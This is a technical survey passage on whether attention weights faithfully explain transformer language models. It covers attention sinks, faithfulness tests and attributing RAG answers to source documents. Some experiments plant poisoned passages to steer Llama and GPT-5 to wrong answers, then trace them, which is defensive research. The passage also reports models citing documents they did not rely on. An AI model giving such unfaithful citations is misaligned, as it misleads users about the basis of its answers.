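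An explanation of a whole answer must also combine scores from many steps. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) averages each input token's score over all the generated words, then tests the resulting ranking by masking tokens. The average can hide sharp differences between steps, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out. It can also miss indirect influence, when a sentence in the prompt shapes an intermediate reasoning step and the model then bases its answer on that step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) follows such chains through the generated text. On two datasets, following the chains improved all five explanation methods tested, in all 40 comparisons based on removing sentences from the prompt.

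Removing a passage is a less certain test for these models. They can often write a plausible sentence from what they learned in training, which, according to *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), limits how well any method can score on comprehensiveness. If a model still gives the same answer without a passage, it may never have used the passage, or it may have used it at first and then relied on its training when the passage was removed.

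## Does it matter that models are now transformers?

In the 2019 tests on text classification, everything the classifier learned about a text passed through one attention layer. A transformer instead computes hundreds of attention weights for each pair of tokens, and much of the information that reaches the output bypasses them. The 2019 results therefore may not hold for transformers, whether they support or challenge the use of attention as an explanation. Tests on newer models also find that raw attention weights are a poor guide to which words matter most, though some of the reasons are different.

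### From one layer to a stack

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the design of the Llama models, which many other open models follow. The text enters as a matrix $H_1$ with one vector per token. Each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, and every block adds its output to what it received:

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + \mathcal{F}_i(\mathrm{norm}(H_i))$$

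The function "norm" rescales each token's vector to a fixed length. An attention block contains several heads, and each head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$ are different linear transformations of the rescaled vectors. $d$ is the number of entries in each query vector, and $M$ blocks attention to later tokens. Each row of $A$ holds one token's attention weights over itself and the tokens before it. The block then joins the heads' outputs and multiplies them by another matrix.

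Anyone drawing an attention heat map of a transformer must now choose which heads to show or whether to average them. GPT-2's smallest version has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 sets of weights for every token, and LLaMA-3.2-3B has 672. Showing one head leaves out the others, and averaging them can hide the few that matter.

The addition in the first formula is the residual connection, which carries a token's own vector forward whether or not any head attends to that token. In the 2019 models, a weight of zero on "waste" removed the word's hidden state from the prediction. In a transformer, a zero weight removes "waste" from one head's average in one layer, but the vector stays at its position and a later layer can still use it.

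Recurrent encoders also mixed information between words, but only before the attention layer. A transformer mixes it at every layer, so the attention weights in layer 20 apply to vectors that 19 earlier layers have blended. The feed-forward blocks also change each vector without using attention weights. Meng and colleagues (2022) traced factual associations in GPT models mainly to those blocks.

### A large weight on a short vector

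A head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, so a position's contribution depends on both. Suppose that a head reads the passage about Mary and John with these weights:

| Position | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "kitchen" | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| "garden" | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The first token has 80 per cent of the attention, but "kitchen" contributes almost twice as much to the head's output. This comparison ignores the directions of the vectors, which also matter. The numbers are invented, but the ratio of the vectors' lengths is realistic. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vector at a heavily attended first token was between a third and a tenth as long as a typical one in the same head. It also pointed slightly away from the others, so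 its contribution is small but not zero.

Short value vectors also affect how to interpret an adversarial test. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can develop nearly the same internal vector as the first token. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and none on one of these full stops, swapping the two weights hardly changes the output, even though the JSD between the original and swapped weights is 0.55, out of a maximum of 0.69. An adversarial search would count this as a success, but we couldn't use it to judge whether the head ranked "kitchen" and "garden" correctly.

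### Why the first token gets so much attention

An attention sink is a position that attracts heavy attention whatever its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token is often the most attended one in 98 per cent of heads. BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions, also has sinks. Its early heads attend heavily to the marker at the start of the input, its middle heads to the marker that separates two texts, and many of its deep heads to full stops. The final punctuation marks that caused errors in word alignment in translation models are a similar case.

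The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even when no token has useful information, and the head can put the surplus on a token with a short value vector because this has little effect on its output. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two heads that other researchers had found. One, in Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker. The other, in Llama 2 7B, spreads its attention over many tokens in computer code but puts almost all of it on the first token in Wikipedia text.

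Ran-Milo proved that a softmax model needs a sink for one simple task of this kind. When a trigger token appears, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, and at every other position it must output zero. Away from the trigger, any attention on ordinary tokens would add their contents to the output unless their value vectors were close to zero, and in that case the model couldn't output their average at the trigger. It therefore has to put nearly all the weight on a fixed token that contributes nothing. A one-layer model must do this at every position except the trigger, and a deeper model must do it in at least one layer at some position. Attention that replaces the softmax with a function whose weights needn't sum to one can solve the same task with no weight on the first token.

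This explains why a sink is useful, but not why it is usually the first token. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, point out that the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention output is just its own value vector. They forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, and measured the share of heads in which it then received more than 0.3 of later tokens' attention on average. That share rose from 0.1 to 74 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0 to 51 per cent in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4 to 15 per cent in Mistral 7B. Changing the position information in the first token's key made little difference. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) gives a related account, in which averaging makes later tokens' vectors less variable and leaves the first token as an outlier.

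Sun and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Their measure of sinks, the sink ratio, was 46.0 per cent in the standard model.

| Change | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Each head has 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 4.1% | 11.3 |
| No training on predictions early in the text (first 1,024 positions) | 13.0% | 10.1 |
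| A gate on each channel of the attention output, computed from the current token's vector | 4.5% | 10.0 |

The gate nearly removed the sinks without worsening perplexity. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate, a way to reduce a head's output when the input doesn't require it. This is compatible with Ran-Milo's proof, which covers softmax attention without a gate.

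Some newer models have such gates. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that earlier work had used one to cut attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and that Qwen3-Next adopted the design. Heat maps from such a model look more sensible, but they don't show the gate's effect. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, so a weight of 0.6 on "kitchen" has little effect where those numbers are close to 0.

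For models without gates, an obvious remedy is to drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights. In the example above, "kitchen" would get 0.75 and "garden" 0.25, which matches their contributions to the output. However, the rescaled map would look the same if the head had put 99.9 per cent of its attention on the first token and contributed almost nothing to the output.

### Shuffling the layers

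Vashishth and colleagues extended their replacement tests to transformers by shuffling the attention weights in a growing number of layers. They used BERT for classification and paired-text tasks, and a standard transformer for translation. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task. In their recurrent models, by contrast, shuffling had lowered accuracy on single texts by 0.7 to 10.7 points.

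They explain that the gate argument fails here because every token supplies its own query, even when there is only one text. In translation, shuffling the decoder's first step or the attention that links the decoder to the source did the most damage, as it almost cut off the source text. The division between single and paired texts, on which Vashishth and colleagues had based their case, therefore disappears in this test, because it was largely a property of the recurrent design.

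As with question answering, the drop in performance doesn't show that the weights rank words correctly, and sinks make the test even harder to interpret. If a shuffle swaps the weights of the first token and "garden" in the example above, the products sum to 0.96 instead of 0.28. A head that was nearly off now makes a large contribution, mostly about an irrelevant word. Some of BERT's drop in performance may have come from turning on idle heads. Shuffling only the weights outside the sinks would separate this effect from the effect of changing how the other words are ranked.

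### Reviews, facts, reading and inference

DeYoung and colleagues provide the widest comparison across tasks, because their ERASER collection applies the same deletion scores to each dataset. The table shows comprehensiveness, the fall in probability when the top-ranked words are removed. The fact-checking dataset is FEVER, and the reading dataset is MultiRC, whose questions depend on several sentences.

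| Data | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention clearly beat a random ranking on film reviews but barely beat it on fact-checking and reading comprehension. On sufficiency, where lower is better, it tied with random on FEVER (both 0.122) and did worse than random on e-SNLI (0.583 against 0.487). These results conflict with the view that attention is more faithful when there is a second text.

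LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it perturbs the input, much as the test does. The gradient lacks this advantage but still beat attention on comprehensiveness in all four datasets. However, attention beat the gradient on sufficiency in every dataset except e-SNLI.

DeYoung and colleagues passed the text through BERT, then an LSTM, then a single additive attention layer. They scored only the last layer's weights, so these scores don't test BERT's own attention. The model is the 2019 design with a transformer underneath. BERT and the LSTM have both mixed information across words before the attention layer, so a weight on a position is weak evidence about the word there. The low scores show that the old kind of heat map still performed poorly with better word representations.

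The model for reports of medical trials, which were too long for BERT, used simple word embeddings and an LSTM. The task was to determine whether a treatment had raised, lowered or not changed an outcome. Attention matched the passages that doctors had marked far better than the gradient did, with a score of 0.506 against 0.016. But removing the words with the most attention barely changed the model's confidence (comprehensiveness was −0.002). The model was poor at the task, with an F1 of 0.429, though its heat maps would have suggested that it had found the right evidence.

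### Words that count against the prediction

An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether a word supported the prediction or opposed it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed the most heavily weighted feature from each input (a word or, for questions about pictures, a region of the image). If the model became more confident in its original answer, the feature had opposed that answer, so they counted a violation.

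The table gives violation rates for attention weights alone and for three ways of combining them with the gradient of the output with respect to each weight.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

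One of their examples is a restaurant review that mentions "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model classified it as negative, and an attention heat map gives both phrases the same kind of shading.

The missing sign is only part of the problem. Multiplying attention weights by the size of the gradient leaves every score positive but still cut violations by at least a third. Much of the error must therefore come from attention weights ranking the wrong feature highest.

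In models with one attention layer, the method in the last row succeeds because it computes each token's exact contribution to the output. Sun and Lu write that output as $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i$, where $s_i$ measures how strongly token $i$ favours a label. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $s_i$, so multiplying it by the weight gives the token's contribution, $\alpha_i s_i$. In a transformer the same product is only an approximation, because changing a weight in one layer also changes everything computed after it.

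Liu and colleagues also multiplied attention weights by the length of the transformed input vectors, but this did about as badly as the weights alone. A vector's length measures how much a position contributes, but not in which direction.

The test is strict in that a rise of 0.001 in confidence counts as much as a rise of 0.3. The rate of 31 per cent also means the top word supported the prediction, or at least didn't oppose it, in most cases.

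The study by Liu and colleagues also provides limited evidence about transformers. It covered six tasks and nine datasets, but its text models were LSTMs and convolutional networks, and its only transformers answered questions about pictures. On that task, raw attention had a violation rate of about 40 per cent both in LXMERT, a transformer, and in BUTD, an older model that isn't one. Violations became more common as the researchers added layers to the text models, so depth may increase violations more than the transformer design does.

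### Raising attention to function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya changed attention inside language models that generate text. They hypothesized that function words and punctuation help a model retain context across a clause. If so, more attention to them might improve predictions.

They added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax, in all layers and heads. At the largest setting, $\delta = 2$, this raised the average attention to those tokens by 24 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B and by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B. The absolute increase was small, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the LLaMA model.

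The change brought no consistent gain. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance between the context and the predicted word. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so its gains and losses roughly cancelled out. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points.

Function words mattered in other experiments. Replacing prepositions in OPT-1.3B did more damage than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances. Inserting commas at likely clause boundaries also harmed predictions less than inserting random content words, although the commas and content words were inserted in different places. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information in their hidden states rather than through the amount of attention they receive.

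The lack of effect in GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B means only that their predictions tolerate a modest shift of attention across all heads at once. It doesn't show that the original weights were a wrong account of what the model used. Training has already adjusted the weights to predict text well, so there is little reason to expect that moving them would improve the predictions, even if the predictions depended on them completely. If they did depend on the weights, moving them should make the predictions worse, and the larger LLaMA model's predictions did get somewhat worse.

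Dangal and Shakya also list several limits. The models had at most 3.2 billion parameters and no instruction training, all the text was English, and the LLaMA results rest on two random seeds. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, so at distances of 40 to 90, where many of the null results occurred, attention sinks may have absorbed the change.

In another experiment, the models had to pick out one made-up name among four after some unrelated text. When the name was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84 per cent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 per cent. Average attention falls faster with distance in the LLaMA model, but both models did better at long distances than at short ones. Average attention to a distant position is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model can use the information there.

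### Attribution methods or individual heads?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that much of this debate is unnecessary. Most papers on attention as explanation want to know which input words mattered for a prediction, and their intended reader is usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input attribution methods, which Bastings and Filippova call saliency methods, were designed for exactly that purpose. One of the simplest scores word $i$ by

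$$\nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the word's embedding and $f_c$ is the model's output for class $c$. Other methods delete one word at a time, or pass relevance backwards from the output through each layer.

Bastings and Filippova's main argument is that saliency methods, such as gradients, usually cover the whole path from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in the middle. The argument is stronger for transformers, which have hundreds of such steps and residual connections that bypass all of them. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead. Convenience doesn't justify using attention either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

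The ERASER results for LIME support Bastings and Filippova's case for attribution methods, as do Liu and colleagues' results, where attention did well only after it was multiplied by a gradient. But attribution methods have problems of their own, some of which Bastings and Filippova concede. Deleting a word can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and some methods give unreliable results. Scores for single words also can't capture how words work together. The methods often disagree, as the tests on paired texts showed, so a developer still has to decide which to trust.

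Bastings and Filippova call the role of attention heads a perfectly good subject of study. They cite Voita and colleagues (2019), who found that a few heads in a translation transformer had specialised functions and that most of the others could be removed. Removing a head and measuring the loss is a causal test that can support a claim such as "this head tracks syntax". Input attribution methods can't support such a claim because they don't analyse the parts of the network separately.

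A clear pattern in a head's attention weights, such as that of the Gemma head that responds to apostrophes, doesn't show what the model would lose without that head. In Maka and colleagues' work on pronoun translation, two heads had an equally clear pattern, but changing their attention made no significant difference to accuracy.

Even when a head passes a causal test, the result gives only limited support for using its heat map as an explanation, because the test measures the head's average contribution over many texts. To explain one prediction, we would also need to know that the head was active on that text, that the vectors it attended to still carried information about the words at those positions, and that no other head would have supplied the same information.

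## Can attention weights show which document an answer came from?

Many language models now answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and adds them to the prompt. Context attribution is the task of identifying which parts of the supplied text an answer depended on. When the parts are whole documents, each document gets a single score, which is less detailed than a heat map of words. A method can pick the right document even if it gives the most weight to the wrong words in it.

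Attention weights are better at showing which document an answer came from than at explaining predictions word by word, but they work best when only selected tokens or heads are counted.

### Supporting an answer and causing it

Suppose a model receives the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" with the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", and answers "Kampala". Anyone can confirm that the document supports the answer by reading it. It is harder to tell whether the document caused the answer, because the model might have said "Kampala" without it.

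*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) sets three increasingly strict conditions for a faithful attribution: the cited document must be among those supplied, its content must support the statement, and the model must have causally relied on it. Automatic citation checks usually compare the document with the statement, so they can test whether the document supports the statement but not whether the model relied on it.

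Models often fail the third condition when they write their own citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful. They call the problem post-rationalization, meaning the model already has an answer and attaches a document that fits. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control they considered missing from earlier tests, and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. The experiments differ, so the lower figure doesn't show that models have improved. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers. The agents cited no more faithfully than the model they were trained from, and one was slightly worse.

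van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B decides to cite. They ran the model twice on each of a set of one-fact questions, once with a supporting document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model preferred to open a citation or end the sentence. In questions like the one about Uganda, copying the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question itself was the same in both runs. The activation at the answer word mattered less than they had expected.

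They conclude that the model may cite a document by matching names in it to names in the question, separately from producing the answer. The cited document may still be the right one, but a model's own citations are weak evidence of what caused its answer, which is a reason to look for better evidence inside the model.

### Averaging attention over a document

The simplest attention method averages the weights from the answer's tokens to each document's tokens. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use this as a baseline. For an answer $Y$ from a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the scores of a context token $i$ and a document $D$ are

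$$a_i = \frac{1}{L H |Y|} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in Y} \alpha^{l,h}_{j,i}, \qquad s(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i \in D} a_i$$

where $\alpha^{l,h}_{j,i}$ is the attention weight from answer token $j$ to context token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $|D|$ is the number of tokens in the document. The document with the highest $s(D)$ counts as the source.

One weakness of this method is that a long document can get a low average even when a few of its words contain the answer. The table gives an invented example with one real source and two irrelevant documents.

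| Document | Tokens | Attention per token | Average | Sum | Average of top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 200 | 0.02 on 10 tokens, 0.0001 on the rest | 0.0011 | 0.219 | 0.02 |
| Short, irrelevant | 20 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Long, irrelevant | 2,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |

Most of the source's attention is on its ten key tokens, but the other 190 lower its average weight to 0.0011, so ranking by average puts the short irrelevant document first. Ranking by total weight puts the source above the short document but below the long one, whose many tokens add up to 0.4. Averaging only the ten highest weights in each document ranks the source first by a wide margin.

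### Choosing the tokens

AttnTrace uses this remedy, averaging the $K$ highest token scores in each passage ($K = 5$ by default). Wang and colleagues found that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops and other delimiters. They link this to attention sinks and suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence.

If they are right, attention to a full stop can show that the model used a passage, even though a heat map of the same weights would highlight only punctuation. But in the translation models described earlier, the final punctuation mark received much attention and contributed almost nothing. A full stop's weight may therefore mean different things in different models, or even in different heads.

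A second weakness appears when several documents lead to the same answer, because attention is split among them. Wang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the largest weight that any one of $m$ relevant tokens can receive in a head. The limit falls as the tokens' key vectors become more alike. If the key vectors are identical, the limit is $1/m$, so with five copies of the same fact, no copy's token can receive more than a fifth of the attention. In their experiments, the largest weight fell as they added passages that led to the same answer while they kept the total context length constant.

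To reduce this competition, AttnTrace gives the model only a random 40 per cent sample of the passages, along with the original answer, and computes the scores. It does this 30 times and averages the results. Each sample is likely to contain fewer competing passages, but the scores then describe how the model attends to smaller sets of passages, not how it attended when it wrote the answer.

Choosing tokens helped most when the draws were small. When each draw contained 10 per cent of the passages and the context had five relevant ones, using the top five tokens instead of all tokens raised precision by 10 per cent and recall by 7 per cent. Values of $K$ between 5 and 10 worked best.

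### Choosing the heads

Another approach is to choose which attention heads to count. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* shows why this matters with an example in which Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football game and a question about one player's shortest field goal. The model's answer listed all three of the player's field goal distances. One head attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

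Its method, the AT2 mentioned earlier, gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{l,h}$:

$$s(D) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{l,h} \left( \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{j \in Y} \sum_{i \in D} \alpha^{l,h}_{j,i} \right)$$

To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and hid about half of the context tokens at random, 32 times for each example. They measured how the probability of the original answer changed and chose the coefficients that best predicted those changes. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

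They tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three question-answering datasets, using 400 examples from each. One measure was the drop in the answer's log-probability when they removed the five highest-scoring sources. The other was how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did better than gradients and plain averaging on both measures, and plain averaging did especially poorly with Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

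Each question in HotpotQA needs information from two of several supplied passages. The answers improved when the model was asked again with only the passages that AT2 ranked highest.

Other researchers look for retrieval heads, which copy information from the context into the output. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) uses them to find the evidence for an answer in a long document with text and images. To choose the heads, the researchers took 90 questions with known evidence and replaced that evidence with material from another document. They kept the heads whose attention to those positions fell most, favouring those with concentrated attention. Such heads are rare, with about 80 per cent of the model's 1,536 heads scoring below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and fewer than 2 per cent scoring above 0.6.

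The table shows F1 scores on 608 test questions for these heads and for the same model, Qwen3-VL-30B, when asked to name the evidence in words.

| Evidence | Asking the model | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.485 | 0.596 |
| Images | 0.617 | 0.776 |
| Both | 0.493 | 0.582 |

Using the selected heads also took about 2 seconds per question, compared with 16 for asking the model. For text, all of the improvement came from finding more of the evidence, which raised recall from 0.382 to 0.621. The heads also highlighted more text that wasn't evidence, which lowered precision from 0.666 to 0.572.

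These results are better evidence of which passages support an answer than of which ones caused Qwen to give it. The test counts passages as correct if another model wrote the question and answer from them, and nobody checked whether Qwen needed them. The researchers call their choice of heads causal, but they measured how replacing the evidence changed the heads' attention, not how changing the heads affected the answer. All the evidence for a question was also in one document, so the test doesn't show how well the heads separate competing sources.

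A fixed list of heads may not suit every word of an answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) instead identifies the active retrieval heads at each step of generation and gives the model only the parts of the context that those heads attend to.

### Comparing attention with removal and gradients

Wang and colleagues compared the methods directly. For each question, they planted five passages that led Llama-3.1-8B to a particular wrong answer, and a search system supplied 50 passages in all. They then used each method to pick the five passages most responsible for the answer. The table shows the share of those five that were planted. Picking at random would score about 0.1.

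| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds per answer (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 27.1 |
| AT2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| The model's own citations | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.9 |
| ContextCite (random removals) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Supplying one passage at a time | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.1 |
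| TracLLM (search with removals) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 135.3 |
| Average attention | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 8.1 |

AttnTrace did best on all three datasets and took a small fraction of TracLLM's time. Plain averaging also did well, despite its weaknesses. Gradients performed close to chance on two datasets, perhaps because they are noisy in long contexts.

Removing one passage at a time worked badly because the other four planted passages still led to the same wrong answer. Supplying one passage at a time worked much better because each planted passage was enough to produce that answer alone. The test counts all five as sources, so methods that identify sufficient passages score better than those that identify necessary ones.

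Removing several passages together avoids this problem. In a version with three planted passages per question, Llama gave the planted answer to 48 per cent of the Natural Questions. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest reduced this to 5 per cent, the same as with no planted passages. The passages AttnTrace found had therefore caused the wrong answers, at least as a group.

Most of the planted passages were each designed to produce an answer on their own, whereas real answers often combine several documents. Wang and colleagues also planted pairs of passages that led to a false answer only together. AttnTrace found 99 per cent of them and TracLLM found 91 per cent. Planted passages may still be easier to find than ordinary sources, since a simple text search for the wrong answer might also find many of them.

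AT2's results are harder to explain. It did worse than plain averaging on all three datasets in the table, although it had beaten plain averaging on the same three in its own evaluation. Wang and colleagues also tested contexts of over 10,000 words with planted sentences that dictated the answer, and there AT2 beat plain averaging (0.87 against 0.77 on MuSiQue, for example). They suggest that different tasks depend on different attention heads, and that AT2 doesn't solve the competition between similar passages. AT2 also learns from the effects of removing passages, which are small when passages are redundant.

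Combining attention with gradients doesn't necessarily help. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* reports a test on MorehopQA, a dataset of questions that need several steps of reasoning. The researchers removed sentences from the highest-ranked down and measured the area under the curve of the answer's probability, where lower is better. For Llama 3 8B, integrated gradients scored 0.474 alone and 0.470 when multiplied by attention weights. Ranking sentences by the effect of removing each one scored 0.341, although a test based on removal favours that method.

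Another test is whether a model can answer from the selected passages alone. *AttentionRetriever* (2026) uses attention to pick passages from long documents. Giving Llama-3.1 8B only those passages cut its input from 14,000 tokens per question to about 380 and lowered its average F1 from 0.369 to 0.334. The score did not fall on MultiFieldQA, but it fell by a third on NarrativeQA. Where the score did not fall, the selected passages were enough to produce the answer, but the model may have used other passages when it had the whole document.

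### Position in the prompt

A document's place in the prompt also affects how much attention it receives. *Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the average attention from the question to each supplied document in ten models. Documents at the beginning and end received more than those in the middle. An irrelevant document at the beginning could therefore receive more attention than the real source in the middle.

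The pattern disappeared when Yi and colleagues removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". They conclude that the pattern depends on the model recognising separate documents. But attention tends to gather on full stops and labels, so removing them could itself have flattened the pattern.

If attention weights depend on a document's position, they aren't necessarily worse explanations. A model may rely more on the first and last documents, in which case those documents should get higher scores. Yi and colleagues gave models two relevant documents and one irrelevant one from HotpotQA, in all six possible orders. The models answered more accurately in the orders where the relevant documents received the most attention, so position seems to affect the answer as well as the weights. But changing the order changes both position and attention, so the experiment can't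 show that attention caused the difference in accuracy.

They also offer a proof that increasing attention to the correct document raises the probability of the right answer more than increasing attention to any other document by the same amount. The proof assumes that the documents' internal representations barely overlap, which is unlikely when two documents report the same fact.

AttnRank measures a model's average attention to each position on about 400 samples, then puts the most relevant documents where attention is highest. This raised Mistral-7B's score from 39.5 with random order to 42.2, but matching documents to attention doesn't always improve answers. For InternLM3-8B it made almost no difference (41.4 against 41.6), and listing the documents from most to least relevant did better, at 42.9.

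One could use the same measurements to correct an attribution by dividing each document's score by the average for its position. An irrelevant document would no longer get the highest score just because it came first. But if the model had relied more on the first document because of its position, the correction would hide that.

Using only selected heads may reduce the problem without such a correction. Yi and colleagues argue that position matters most in a model's early layers and content in its later ones. *AttnComp* (2025) found that certain heads in the middle layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models gave noticeably more attention to relevant evidence. Averaging over all heads mixes these with heads whose attention depends mainly on position.

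### What the model already knows

In the example about Uganda, a model that learned the answer in training will still output "Kampala" after someone removes the document. Methods based on removal will then give the document a score near zero, as they would a document about football. A low score can therefore mean either that a document is irrelevant or that the model can produce the answer without it.

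Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by controlling what the models knew. They fine-tuned three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on a collection of cybersecurity texts and created contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each context combined three passages from those texts with three from a collection not used in fine-tuning. They applied four attribution methods, including ContextCite and TracLLM, to each model before and after fine-tuning.

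The rankings changed considerably. On a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking, agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across the methods, where 1 means no change. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.3, so the lowest results are close to chance. Three of the methods calculate their scores from the answer's probability, and those scores generally fell after fine-tuning.

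Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because they want a passage that supports the answer to get credit even if the model has already learned its content. But if the aim is to find what caused the answer, a lower score may be correct, because the fine-tuned model may no longer depend on the passage.

Their second result is harder to dismiss. They adapted each method to decide whether a passage's content came only from the context or was also in the model's training data. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So someone who sees a low score can't tell which of the two explanations applies.

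The experiment also measured redundancy between passages. For the largest model before fine-tuning, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest were enough on their own to produce the full context's entire accuracy gain. Removing those three lost only 44 per cent of that gain, because the remaining passages could supply some of the same information. A document can therefore be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, even when nobody has planted copies.

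None of the four methods uses attention weights, so it is uncertain how well these results apply to attention. AT2 learns from removals and probably has the same difficulty. Plain averaging of attention weights could make the opposite mistake, crediting the document about Kampala if the model attends strongly to it, even though the model would have given the same answer without that document. TokenShapley, one of the four methods, uses hidden states instead of the answer's probability. Its scores changed only slightly after fine-tuning, but its rankings still agreed poorly (0.42 to 0.46), so using a model's internals doesn't remove the problem.

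Ranking documents by attention also always puts one first, even if the answer came entirely from training. *AttnComp* reports that attention to the first token of the context rises as the context becomes less relevant. That rise could be a warning sign, but the model may not have used a document even if it was relevant.

### Finding the source with another model's attention

Developers of closed models don't publish their attention weights, so Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace answers that other models had written. They gave Llama the documents and the other model's answer, then computed the scores from its attention. For GPT-5's answers on Natural Questions, AttnTrace found 97 per cent of the planted passages, the same share as for Llama's own answers. Removing the passages it ranked highest reduced how often GPT-5 gave the planted answer from 42 to 4 per cent.

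AttnTrace found what caused GPT-5's answers by using Llama's attention weights, without access to GPT-5's. This is useful for tracing an answer to its source, but Llama's weights show which parts of the documents Llama connects with the answer, not what happened inside GPT-5. Those parts will often be the right ones because both models read the same text. The same kind of matching may account for part of AttnTrace's success at finding the source of Llama's own answers. Accuracy at locating sources is therefore limited evidence that attention weights reflect how the answering model reached its answer, and even weaker evidence of which words in the source mattered.

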